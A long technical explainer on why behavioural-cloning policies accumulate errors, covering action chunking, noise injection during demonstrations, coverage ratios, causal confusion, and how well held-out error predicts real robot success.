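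A clone that copies this behaviour will play u = ap − 0.6q near the origin, where a is its reaction to p. Its first action then changes p to (1.4 + a)p on machine A and (a − 0.9)p on machine B. Deviations in p shrink only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4 on A, and between −0.1 and 1.9 on B. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a shrinks deviations on both machines. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes them grow by 15% per step on either machine.

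Copying the expert creates the danger on machine A. Without any control, a deviation in p changes q, which then pushes p back. The expert's −0.6q term cancels that push, which does no harm because the expert also controls p directly. The clone copies the cancellation, but its training data contain no examples of the expert controlling p.

The construction also needs a source of error that first moves p away from zero. This comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. The theorem relies on both an imperfect fit in one region and missing information about feedback in another, which is a common combination in practice.

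Because the bound depends only on the kind of policy, it also covers offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a system built this way. As they trained a plain clone, its validation loss fell but it performed worse in rollouts. Random actions kept the deviation smaller than any learned policy did, because the system is stable when left alone. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than plain cloning, and executing several actions at a time improved it further.

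If the dynamics may be open-loop unstable, a more sophisticated policy cannot, in general, prevent errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, the rollout error can be of order 2ᵀεₙ, up to a fixed limit. The result holds even for policies with memory, randomness and sudden jumps. The proof requires a state with at least 8 ln(2T) dimensions, which is 43 for a task of 100 steps. In a one-dimensional system, a policy with memory can avoid this error growth by inferring from its last action how the system responds.

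Both theorems describe worst cases and assume that the learner does not know the dynamics. An engineer with a reliable model of the machine can prevent the exponential growth by rejecting every candidate policy that fails to stabilise the model, although the search may take a lot of computation.

### When the recordings contain enough variation

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved a positive result for plain cloning. The expert must keep the system closed-loop stable, though the machine may be unstable on its own. The policies must be smooth, and the recorded states at each step after the first must spread smoothly around the usual path. If the training error is also small enough, the rollout error grows only linearly with T, apart from a term for the rare states at the edge of the spread.

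Spread in the recorded states helps because a clone that is accurate across a whole neighbourhood must also get roughly right how the action changes with the state. In the opening example, suppose the recorded values of x have a typical size of 0.1 and the clone's actions are typically off by 0.01. A clone of the form u = −kx must then have k between about 1.1 and 1.3, so every deviation shrinks at least tenfold per step. If x varied by only 0.001 in the recordings, the same action error would allow k to be wrong by 10. For this machine, the clone is stable only if its typical action error is smaller than the typical spread of x. A held-out error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the recorded states vary.

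### Why the guarantee for logarithmic loss does not carry over

This seems to conflict with the Walker2d experiment in the previous section, where longer runs did not make the clones worse. But Foster, Block and Misra's theorem depends on how often the clone leaves the expert's exact path, and with continuous actions and a deterministic expert, the clone always leaves it. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with slope at most 1 from n exact samples. The learner's typical error can be as small as 1/n, but the probability that its answer is exactly right is zero. Even if an evaluator counts only errors above some tolerance, an error within the tolerance can still grow.

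Logarithmic loss works better when the expert's actions vary. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the lost reward is at most of order T times the summed action error if the expert's runs are stable and the clone's action probabilities change only slightly when the state changes slightly. A clone that has drifted a little then usually takes the action it would have taken on the expert's path, and the stable machine returns to that path. Adding random noise to a policy makes its action probabilities change gradually in this way. If the expert is deterministic, though, the noise counts as action error, so adding it doesn't improve the guarantee. If the expert's actions vary by the same amount, the clone's noise adds no action error.

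The Walker2d result does not contradict the exponential bounds, which show that small errors can grow exponentially in some systems but not how common those systems are. Variation in the demonstrations may have supplied the missing information about feedback, though that is a conjecture. The result is also weak evidence about other robots, since plain cloning had clear trouble on two similar simulations described below.

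Another way to make logarithmic loss usable is to round each action to one of a finite number of values, called *quantisation*. Many robot systems built on language-model architectures do this. For a stable system with an expert whose rounded actions are random, Cao and Xie bound the lost reward by

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+T^2\varepsilon_q ,$$

up to constants, where ε_q is the rounding error and the rest of the notation is as before. This also requires the policies to be smooth in the sense just described. The rounding error now costs T² instead of an exponential factor, but more data doesn't reduce it. Splitting the range from −1 to 1 into 256 equal bins gives an error of up to 0.004. At 100 steps, the second term is then about 40, out of a maximum reward of 100, so the bound is already loose.

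Equal bins are safer than a learned set of representative actions. They always put two nearly identical actions in the same bin or in neighbouring ones, whereas a learned set can assign them to values that are far apart. Cao and Xie constructed a stable task on which a learned set has a tiny average error on the expert's data but still loses reward in proportion to T. A project that needs quantised actions should start with equal bins and should not choose between methods by average rounding error alone.

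### Executing actions in short sequences

If reacting to the state can make a stable machine unstable, reacting less often may help. In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state, predicts the next several actions and executes them all before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that if the machine is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the rollout error is at most the error on the expert's data times a constant that does not depend on T.

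For example, suppose the machine shrinks a deviation by 20% per step, and the policy's next reaction can multiply whatever remains by 5. After a chunk of 8 steps, 17% of the deviation is left, and the reaction can bring it back to 84% of its original size, so deviations shrink from one chunk to the next. If the reaction were five times as strong, a chunk of 15 steps would be enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the reaction's strength. The proof also requires the clone's planned actions to be stable under the dynamics implicit in the plan, a condition that ordinary training doesn't enforce.

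Predicting a sequence but executing only its first action does not give this protection. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, using a deterministic expert and full state information. Executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted sequence mattered much less.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) showed that open-loop execution is often unnecessary. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step using an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policy did better than chunking.

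| Success rate (%) | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Their theory explains part of this. It assumes that the machine doesn't amplify deviations by itself and that the policy's error in each action is at most as large as the deviation it sees, apart from a small fitting error. If the policy reacts at every step, a deviation e can cause an action error e, which doubles the deviation, so over T steps it can grow by a factor of order 2ᵀ. If the policy chooses k actions from one observation, each action adds at most e, so the deviation grows to at most (k + 1)e over k steps and by a factor of order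 (k + 1)^(T/k) over T steps. Lazzati and colleagues proved the same upper bound for a policy with a delay of k steps. For T = 20 and k = 5, the factor is 2²⁰, or about a million, if the policy reacts at every step, and 6⁴, or 1,296, if it chooses five actions at a time.

These numbers measure how much delayed reaction can help in the worst case and are not predictions for a particular robot. For an arm that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, Lazzati and colleagues give much smaller factors, of order T² for single actions and T²/k for chunks or delays.

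The demonstrators also differ from the simple policies in the theory. On Libero-90, recorded at 20 steps per second, a human's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps, or half a second, earlier. People react late, and they also pause. For example, demonstrators who had reached a drawer handle stopped for several steps before pulling the drawer open. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has been waiting.

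On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the rest, and on three tasks with a real robot arm it matched or exceeded chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to *ensembling*, the gain from combining several imperfect predictors, here one for each delay. They suggest training several policies from different random starting points and combining them. With chunking, this raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. But at 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, so a fast controller may still have to execute short sequences of actions.

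Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give even more weight to the demonstrator's memory. They trained policies that took two camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many of these the robot executed before the policy used new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted experts whose actions depended only on the policy's inputs, executing one action at a time worked best on all four simulated tasks. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the script for a furniture assembly task, an intermediate number was best again.

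Compounding error did matter when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations of the furniture task, even the policy trained on the memoryless script did best with four actions at a time. With 200 or more, this advantage largely disappeared. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain why Zhang and colleagues still found a benefit from chunking with a memoryless expert on Tool Hang. Another possible explanation is that the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could make its behaviour look as though it depended on the past.

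Giving the policy more memory reduced the need for chunks. On the furniture task, with 200 human demonstrations and 16 to 20 frames of history, the best policies took a new observation after every one or two actions. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with 8 frames that executed 2 actions at a time succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The best policy with 2 frames executed 8 actions at a time and succeeded in 15. A difference of three trials could easily be chance, but results from simulation and a second real task showed the same trend.

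Action chunks are therefore a sensible default for a robot arm with a stable position controller and at most about 100 demonstrations, and the number of actions executed from each chunk is worth testing separately. With several hundred demonstrations, a longer history and more frequent observation are worth trying. More frequent observation also lets the robot react when something slips.

### How the controller changes an error

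The position controller that makes chunking safe has settings of its own. It turns the policy's target position into motor forces, pulling the joint towards the target with a strength called *stiffness* and resisting motion with a strength called *damping*. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed how errors in the target pass through such a controller. For a single joint with stiffness α, damping β and independent random target errors of intensity σ², the variance of the joint's position error settles at

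$$\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

Low stiffness and high damping therefore give the smallest errors. Doubling the stiffness doubles the position variance, so a clone with 30% lower validation loss at the stiffer setting would still have 1.4 times the variance. Seo's limit on the probability of failure depends on the product of the validation loss and the controller's amplification, so ranking two settings by loss alone can put them in the wrong order. Seo set out to explain earlier experiments by Bronars and colleagues, in which cloning did best with low stiffness and high damping despite a higher validation loss.

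The analysis treats errors as independent from one step to the next, but persistent errors behave differently. If the clone always aims a centimetre too far left, Seo's equations imply that the joint ends up a centimetre too far left at any stiffness. The settings also affect which targets the demonstrator must command, so a project should choose them before recording.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

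Chunking fails on machines that need constant correction. On the machine in the opening example, a chunk of ten steps lets a deviation grow sixfold before the policy observes it. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking also ruined the clone's performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

Their remedy for this case changes how the data is collected. While the expert acts, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine executes it, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended. In the opening example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 moves x away from 0, and the expert answers with u = −1.2x. The recordings now show how the expert reacts, so a few are enough to determine k.

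Zhang and colleagues proved that this works for smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, even if they are open-loop unstable. The noise has to stay below a limit set by the smoothness of the dynamics and the policies. Training on an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs then gives

$$J_{\text{rollout}}\;\lesssim\;\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{recorded}},$$

where the two J's are squared errors summed over a run, σ is the size of the noise, and the hidden constant depends on the system. The factor T replaces the exponential one. This does not contradict the theorem about unstable systems, since that theorem applies to recordings of undisturbed runs.

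The noise does not have to cover every direction in the state space, because a clone's errors enter the machine through its actions, just as the noise does. The noise therefore produces the most varied data in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the directions it barely affects are mostly harmless.

If the recording kept the disturbed action instead of the intended one, the clone would learn the wrong actions. On HalfCheetah, with disturbances of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended actions improved the clone. The recipe also includes undisturbed runs because noise can shift the average path in a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on disturbed runs alone can leave an error that more data won't remove. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the exact mix of disturbed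 and undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed runs.

Noise injection is older than this theory. DART, published by Laskey and colleagues in 2017, also disturbs the demonstrator, but it shapes the noise using statistics on the learner's errors from several rounds. With large enough noise, the one-round recipe performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DART and as DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner has reached. On Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, Zhang and colleagues found the one-round recipe more reliable. DAgger could do worse because the early clones performed badly and led it to collect unhelpful states, and DART could do worse because it shaped its noise too aggressively.

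The experts in these experiments were trained networks, which respond to disturbances immediately and don't tire. A human who reacts half a second late may record an action suited to an earlier state, and may find the disturbed machine hard to control. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. Within the safe range, larger disturbances gave better clones, but each one has to be small enough for the demonstrator to correct. Near a ditch or a patient's artery, there may be no disturbance small enough to correct, in which case the disturbed demonstrations have to come from a simulator.

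## Checking whether the demonstrations cover what the learner will meet

Disturbing the expert's actions produces demonstrations from states that a good expert would otherwise avoid. Whether a project needs these demonstrations depends on which states its recordings already contain and how often the learner will end up in others. Two published ratios quantify this, but they measure different things.

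### Two ratios

Spencer and colleagues compare the learner with the expert. Their C is the largest value, over all states, of

$$\frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)},$$

where the top line is how often the learner visits state s and the bottom line is how often the expert does. In the lane-keeping example from the first section, the human was near the edge in 0.1% of frames and the clone in 20%, so C is 200. If u is the most that a single wrong action can cost once the expert takes over, they prove that

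$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\min\{\,T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon\,\},$$

with J standing for total cost. Coverage therefore improves on the quadratic bound when Cu is smaller than T. For a minute of driving at 25 decisions a second, with C = 200 and u = 1, the improvement is a factor of 7.5.

The bound is loose because it applies the worst ratio to every error. In the example, the clone was wrong in 1.05% of the human's frames, and multiplying that by 200 gives a bound of 210%, although the clone's true error rate on the road was 10.8%. Splitting the states into regions, each with its own ratio, is more informative. Edge frames contribute 0.05 percentage points of error on the human's data and 10 points on the road, while central frames contribute 1 point on the human's data and 0.8 on the road. The numerator of the ratio has to come from rollouts, so C can't be calculated from recordings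 alone.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a ratio that leaves the learner out. Their *concentrability coefficient* C\* is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\le\;C^{*}\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a .$$

Here d\* is how often the best policy is in state s and takes action a, and μ is how often that pair occurs in the data. If the demonstrator is the best policy, C\* is 1. Much of the earlier theory of offline reinforcement learning required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, even bad ones, which in effect means the data must cover every state and action that any policy could reach.

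A perfect driver's recordings have C\* = 1, but C can still be infinite because they contain nothing from the verge. A C\* near 1 shows that the demonstrator is close to optimal, but not whether the data cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

C\* is useful when conditions change between recording and use. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, bound a clone's shortfall, for tasks whose total reward is at most 1, by

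$$\frac{(C^{*}-1)\,T}{2}+\frac{|S|\,T}{N},$$

up to constants and logarithms, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of recorded decisions. At T = 100, a C\* of 1.01 already makes the first term 0.5, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. They point out that C\* rises above 1 even with a flawless expert if runs start from different places than they did during recording. Suppose a cup stood on the right in 10% of demonstrations and stands there in half of the runs afterwards. The ratio for right-hand runs is 5. The bound is too gloomy in this case, since the expert's actions are still correct wherever the cup stands. The practical effect is that the right-hand side has a fifth of the examples that matched recordings would have supplied.

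When states consist of camera images and joint angles, no two are identical, so a ratio needs a definition of "near". In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling measured nearness as the distance from each of ten test placements to the closest green ball in the training data. The median was 25 mm with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200.

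The two hardest placements were also the furthest from the smallest training set, at 60 and 38 mm, and the arm succeeded there in 22% and 25% of all rollouts. At the easiest placement, 9 mm from a training ball, it succeeded in 45%. Ten placements are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.053). With 200 demonstrations, every placement had a training ball within 11 mm, and distance no longer predicted success. This suggests that measuring the distance from each starting position to the nearest demonstrated one is a quick first check, though it doesn't cover anything that happens after the first frame.

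### What N demonstrations leave out

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a finite set of demonstrations misses. They assume a finite number of states and a learner that copies a deterministic expert wherever some demonstration reached the same state at the same time step, and guesses everywhere else. Among the states the expert visits, the learner can therefore make errors only in those that no demonstration reached at that time step. The total probability of these states is the *missing mass*.

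A state that the expert visits with probability p is absent from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected missing mass is therefore

$$\sum_{s} p_s\,(1-p_s)^N\;\le\;\frac{|S|}{e\,N}\;\approx\;0.37\,\frac{|S|}{N}.$$

Common states add almost nothing to the sum because some demonstration will have reached them, and extremely rare states add almost nothing because they hardly ever occur. States with p = 1/(N + 1) add the most, since they are just rare enough to be missed, but each adds at most 1/(eN). Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly larger constant 4/9 in place of 1/e. Putting the summed error rate into Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound gives a loss of order |S|T²/N.

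They also built a task on which no method does better. Almost every state has probability 1/(N + 1), so N demonstrations leave about 37% of these rare states unseen. The expert's action leads to a new random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Letting the learner question the expert during N runs doesn't help, because a wrong action ends the useful part of the run and following the expert only produces another demonstration. The factor of T² is compatible with Foster, Block and Misra's theorem, since the policies here have a separate rule for each time step. Knowing the dynamics helps, because the learner can then choose its actions in unseen states so that its visits match those in a held-out half of the demonstrations. This reduces T² to T^1.5.

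If a task has 500 rare situations, each of which occurs in one run out of 1,000, the probability that a given situation is missing from 1,000 demonstrations is 0.999^1000, or 37%. About 184 of the 500 would therefore remain unseen. Although each situation is negligible on its own, a new run would meet at least one of those 184 with probability 1 − 0.999^184, or about 17%.

Ten times as much data usually won't remove the problem, because some situations are even rarer. It nearly would if all rare situations were equally rare. Suppose the task also has 5,000 situations that each occur in one run out of 10,000, and 50,000 that each occur in one out of 100,000. The table gives the share of new runs that include a situation missing from the demonstrations.

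| Demonstrations | Only the 500 situations | With the rarer ones added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 17% | 68% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 47% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 17% |

With the longer tail, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the share by only a factor of four, which is why more demonstrations of the same kind often help slowly.

A team can estimate its position on this curve with the Good-Turing method, by counting the situations that occur in exactly one demonstration and dividing by the number of demonstrations. The result approximates the number of unseen situations to expect in the next run. In the first example, about 184 situations occur exactly once in 1,000 runs, giving 0.18 per run, which matches the 17%. The team has to decide what counts as one situation. Because a network that generalises well may handle many situations it has never seen, the failure rate should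 be lower than this estimate of exposure.

It also counts only what the *expert* would meet. Some rare situations, such as a dropped ladder in the road, occur at the same rate for expert and learner. Others come from the learner's own mistakes, and the more skilled the expert, the fewer of these the data contains. If an average driver touches the kerb in one run out of 100, then 1,000 demonstrations contain about ten recoveries. If an excellent driver does so in one run out of 10,000, there is a 10% chance that the recordings contain even one. However good the driver was, the clone's own errors will determine how often it touches the kerb. Noise injection, described in the previous section, directly raises the share of demonstrations that contain recoveries, while more recordings of excellent driving barely change it.

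### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues combine coverage with the question of whether the learner's model can represent the expert, and distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Model can represent the expert | Ratio C | Extra cost of a clone | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | yes | any | falls towards 0 with more data | more data, a richer model |
| Goldilocks | no | finite | min{TCuε, T²ε} | reweight the recordings, using a simulator |
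| Hard | no | infinite | T²ε | go back to the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, the recordings contain some examples of recovery, but training gives them too little weight. The simplest version of ALICE, Spencer and colleagues' method, runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches. It then multiplies the loss on each recorded example by an estimate of how often the learner visits that state relative to the demonstrator. The extra cost is of order Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in estimating the ratio. In the lane example, an edge frame would count 200 times as much as before. With only one such frame per 1,000, the result depends heavily on a few moments of driving, and in practice Spencer and colleagues shrink the weights towards 1.

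Spencer and colleagues argue from a rerun of standard control tasks that the common benchmarks are easy. They trained clones on 25 demonstrations by a reinforcement-learning agent and averaged the scores over seven random seeds. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the clone scored 3,258 against the agent's 3,554. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against 4,487. The gap was largest on the four-legged Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186 and scores varied widely. They call for benchmarks in which the expert and learner use different kinds of model but the expert still visits enough states. A good score on the existing benchmarks is weak evidence that cloning will work with human demonstrators, because a network may be unable to represent their reasons for acting.

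The regimes describe what happens with unlimited data, so behavioural cloning can still fail on an "easy" task when demonstrations are limited. The task with 500 rare situations is in the easy regime if the model can represent the expert, but after 1,000 demonstrations, one rollout in six still meets a situation that the demonstrations don't include. With continuous actions, any small remaining error can also grow exponentially, as the previous section showed.

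### When the learner copies a trace of the action

Recordings can contain every input value many times and still lack important combinations of those values. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the lamp is on. That rule fits nearly every recorded frame, because the lamp is on throughout each stop except at the start. When the clone drives, the lamp stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake.

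Any input that reveals the previous action can have this effect. If a driver changes pedals once every four seconds and the camera takes 25 frames a second, the rule "repeat the last action" is right in 99% of frames, but a car that follows it never changes pedals.

The clearest numbers de Haan and colleagues report come from a simulated driving study by Dequan Wang and co-workers, who trained two clones with the same architecture and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input.

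| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The clone with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the video game Pong by showing the previous action as a small symbol on the screen, which lowered both the clone's loss on held-out data and its score.

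They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They then run these policies in the environment and use each run's total reward to decide which inputs to keep. On two simple control tasks this took tens of runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers only the case where the misleading input is the previous action, and its remedy needs no contact with the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state of runs, which an experimenter can usually control, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. Their method needs neither rewards nor further answers from the expert, but they tested it only on two small control problems.

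Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In these experiments the learner can observe the previous state and action, so there is no hidden cause. With unlimited data containing every combination, a clone would learn the right rule. They blame limited data or a model that can't represent the expert. When they repeated earlier experiments with stronger optimisation and other kinds of model, cloning gave reasonable results. They accept that a cause the learner can't observe would cause harm even with infinite data.

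Both accounts predict that the extra input will lower held-out error but make rollouts worse. Training policies with and without the suspect input and comparing their rollouts tests for this directly. Always dropping history would be a mistake, since longer histories improved Zeng and colleagues' policies for furniture assembly and pill tipping.

In a recent study by Cowling, the demonstrators paused briefly before first moving the arm, so the recordings began with idle frames in which the correct action was to stay still. Diffusion Policy, trained on these recordings, never left the rest position in 96% of its rollouts. Cutting the idle frames from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Lighting also contributed. The test room was darker than the recordings, and models trained with the idle frames started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared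 with 2 of 50 in dim light.

### Hold out whole runs

The easiest check is a test on held-out demonstrations. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if frames are split at random, nearly every test frame has a near-copy in the training set and a model can score well by memorising. Each demonstration therefore has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Cowling held out 25 of 225 demonstrations, drawn from all nine recording sessions, and wrote the scoring program so that it will not run if a held-out demonstration appears in a model's training list.

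Holding out whole runs also lets us test the clone on situations absent from the training set. In the example with 500 rare situations, about four of 25 held-out runs would contain such a situation, and the errors in those runs show how well the clone generalises. A random split of frames would put parts of the same rare event in both the training and held-out sets.

Held-out runs from the same room, operator and week as the training runs can't show whether the demonstrations cover different conditions. If any of these will change in use, all runs from at least one room, operator or week should be held out, depending on what will change. However the demonstrations are split, they won't include states that arise only from the learner's mistakes.

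### Compare held-out error with rollouts

Several studies from 2026 seem to contradict one another on how far held-out error can stand in for rollouts. Most report a *rank correlation* between error and success, which is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success and 0 if the two are unrelated.

In some studies, offline measures closely track how well policies perform when run. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.98 between offline error and success across 50 policies for simulated kitchen tasks. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) compared training loss, validation loss and the error of predicted actions on held-out data with success on real robots, and found that action error had the strongest negative correlation. *The Great March 100* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on ten real tasks. Their average action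 errors were 0.033, 0.025 and 0.023, and they completed 7%, 32% and 54% of the subtasks respectively. For driving, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods between success and a combined score that includes collisions and progress.

Cowling compared the held-out error of 82 trained models with their success in 930 rollouts on the real arm. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among models trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. Across kinds of policy, lower error went with lower success, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

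Much of the disagreement comes from which policies a study compares. When the policies range from very poor to good, almost any sensible measure will correlate strongly with performance. Choosing between two decent candidates is harder, and *WorldToken* itself warns that small differences in error are a weak basis for ranking them. In Wang and colleagues' results, the error fell by only 7% between the two better policies, while subtask success rose from 32% to 54%. On one of the ten tasks, the policy with the largest error did best.

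Held-out demonstrations can't contain some of the failures that a policy makes. The demonstrator always moved the arm in the end, so held-out error doesn't measure whether a policy will stay still forever. Two of the policies Cowling tested, SmolVLA and π0.5, start from pretrained vision-language models, and their held-out errors are comparable because both cover the same 50 steps. The errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only rollouts in which the arm moved, the figures were 71% and 73%. Among those rollouts, SmolVLA's held-out error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. The study covers one task on one arm, with about ten rollouts per model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The problem itself should be general, because it follows from how people make demonstrations.

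*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a compressed copy of a larger robot policy did well on held-out recordings but collapsed in closed-loop use. On the recordings, the copy reached 99.6% of the original's score for predicting the gripper and matched the original on the direction of movement.

Held-out error is more useful when it is calculated from the actions the policy outputs, over a stated number of steps. The training loss in Diffusion Policy and similar methods instead measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration. In Cowling's runs, that loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out data while the error of the actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have ended training after a tenth of the schedule. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) had already reported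 success rising along with validation loss, and found that a larger validation set did not help in choosing a policy.

The other refinement, from *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), is to measure error only on the parts of a demonstration that decide whether the task succeeds, such as the moment of grasping. This tracked rollout success better than the error over all frames. It still gives a worse score to a policy that solves the task in a way no demonstrator used, and it is less suited to tasks that depend on planning or memory.

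Held-out error is therefore useful for finding broken training runs and deciding when to stop training. A project should use rollouts to choose between trained policies, and record separately how often each policy fails to start. Cowling also proposes testing for this failure offline by feeding the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second.

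### Start from disturbed states

Ordinary rollouts mostly show the states the learner reaches often. Starting some rollouts off course reveals the rarer ones sooner. The earlier test used a deliberate wrong action to check whether one mistake leads to more. To measure coverage, the tester varies the size of the disturbance, for example by starting a gripper 1, 2, 4 and 8 cm from its usual path, and notes where success falls off. If success holds up to 4 cm, the clone has some margin when ordinary rollouts stray by 1 cm, but the demonstrations are too narrow when they stray by 5 cm.

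This check, like Pomerleau's shifted images, covers only the kinds of departure that somebody thought to try. Changes in lighting, a different operator's table or a pause mid-task may matter more than changes in position. A small number of trials also limits the check, since 30 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Where a failed recovery would injure someone or break the machine, the disturbed starts are better run in a simulator, though the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

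### Train several models and see where they disagree

If several networks fit the recordings equally well but choose different actions in some state, the recordings do not determine the action there. A project can train five networks from different random starting weights, let one of them act, and log how much their chosen actions differ at each step. This needs no expert, so it works even in states where nobody knows the right action. De Haan and colleagues used disagreement among their policies to choose which states to show the expert. This beat DAgger with far fewer expert queries on the two control tasks, but was ineffective on the Atari games.

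Disagreement between the networks can be a false alarm when there are several good ways to act, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Misreading agreement is more dangerous, because networks with the same architecture and data tend to make the same mistakes. If all five have learned to repeat the previous action, they will agree at every step.

Models trained on the same demonstrations can agree closely even in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The recordings of the unstable machine from the previous section don't determine the reaction k, so training leaves k at its starting value. Five models that start with k near 0 will all do almost nothing in response to a gust of wind, and the deviation will grow by nearly 20% per step. Starting the models from widely different weights, or giving them different architectures, makes such a gap in the demonstrations easier to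 see.

Averages over held-out frames can also hide important disagreements between models. Cowling trained four copies of SmolVLA on the same 200 demonstrations, and their held-out errors differed by about 1%. On the robot, they started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts. Models are therefore best compared at the decisions that change the course of a run, such as the first movement or closing the gripper.

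## Tasks that need long-term planning

Lane keeping takes many decisions, but hardly any need planning, because the road in view nearly determines the steering angle. A chess player makes perhaps 40 moves in a game, and one of them may be right only because of what it makes possible ten moves later. The 2018 warning about long-term objectives is about how far ahead the expert had to look before making each decision, which the horizon doesn't measure because it only counts the decisions.

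If the expert is a program that searches through possible futures, a team can measure how much the task depends on planning by rerunning the program on recorded states with a tenth of the usual search and counting how many actions get worse. For the same comparison, a human expert can repeat some decisions with very little time to think. If 1% of the actions get worse, the task is mostly reactive, but the clone needs a separate test on that 1%, because an average over all decisions would hide how well it does there.

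### What the recordings leave out

The behavioural cloning loss gives every step the same weight. In a recorded chess game, an obvious recapture counts as much as the quiet move that decided the game, so a network can greatly reduce its average loss by learning only the obvious moves.

The recordings also show the move the expert chose but not the search that led to it. A player may consider three moves and reject two of them because they lose a rook six moves later. The recording shows only the third move. The learner has to learn to get from the position to that move without any examples of the reasoning in between. It also doesn't learn how bad the rejected moves were, because the training loss treats a move that is almost as good and a move that loses the game immediately as equally wrong.

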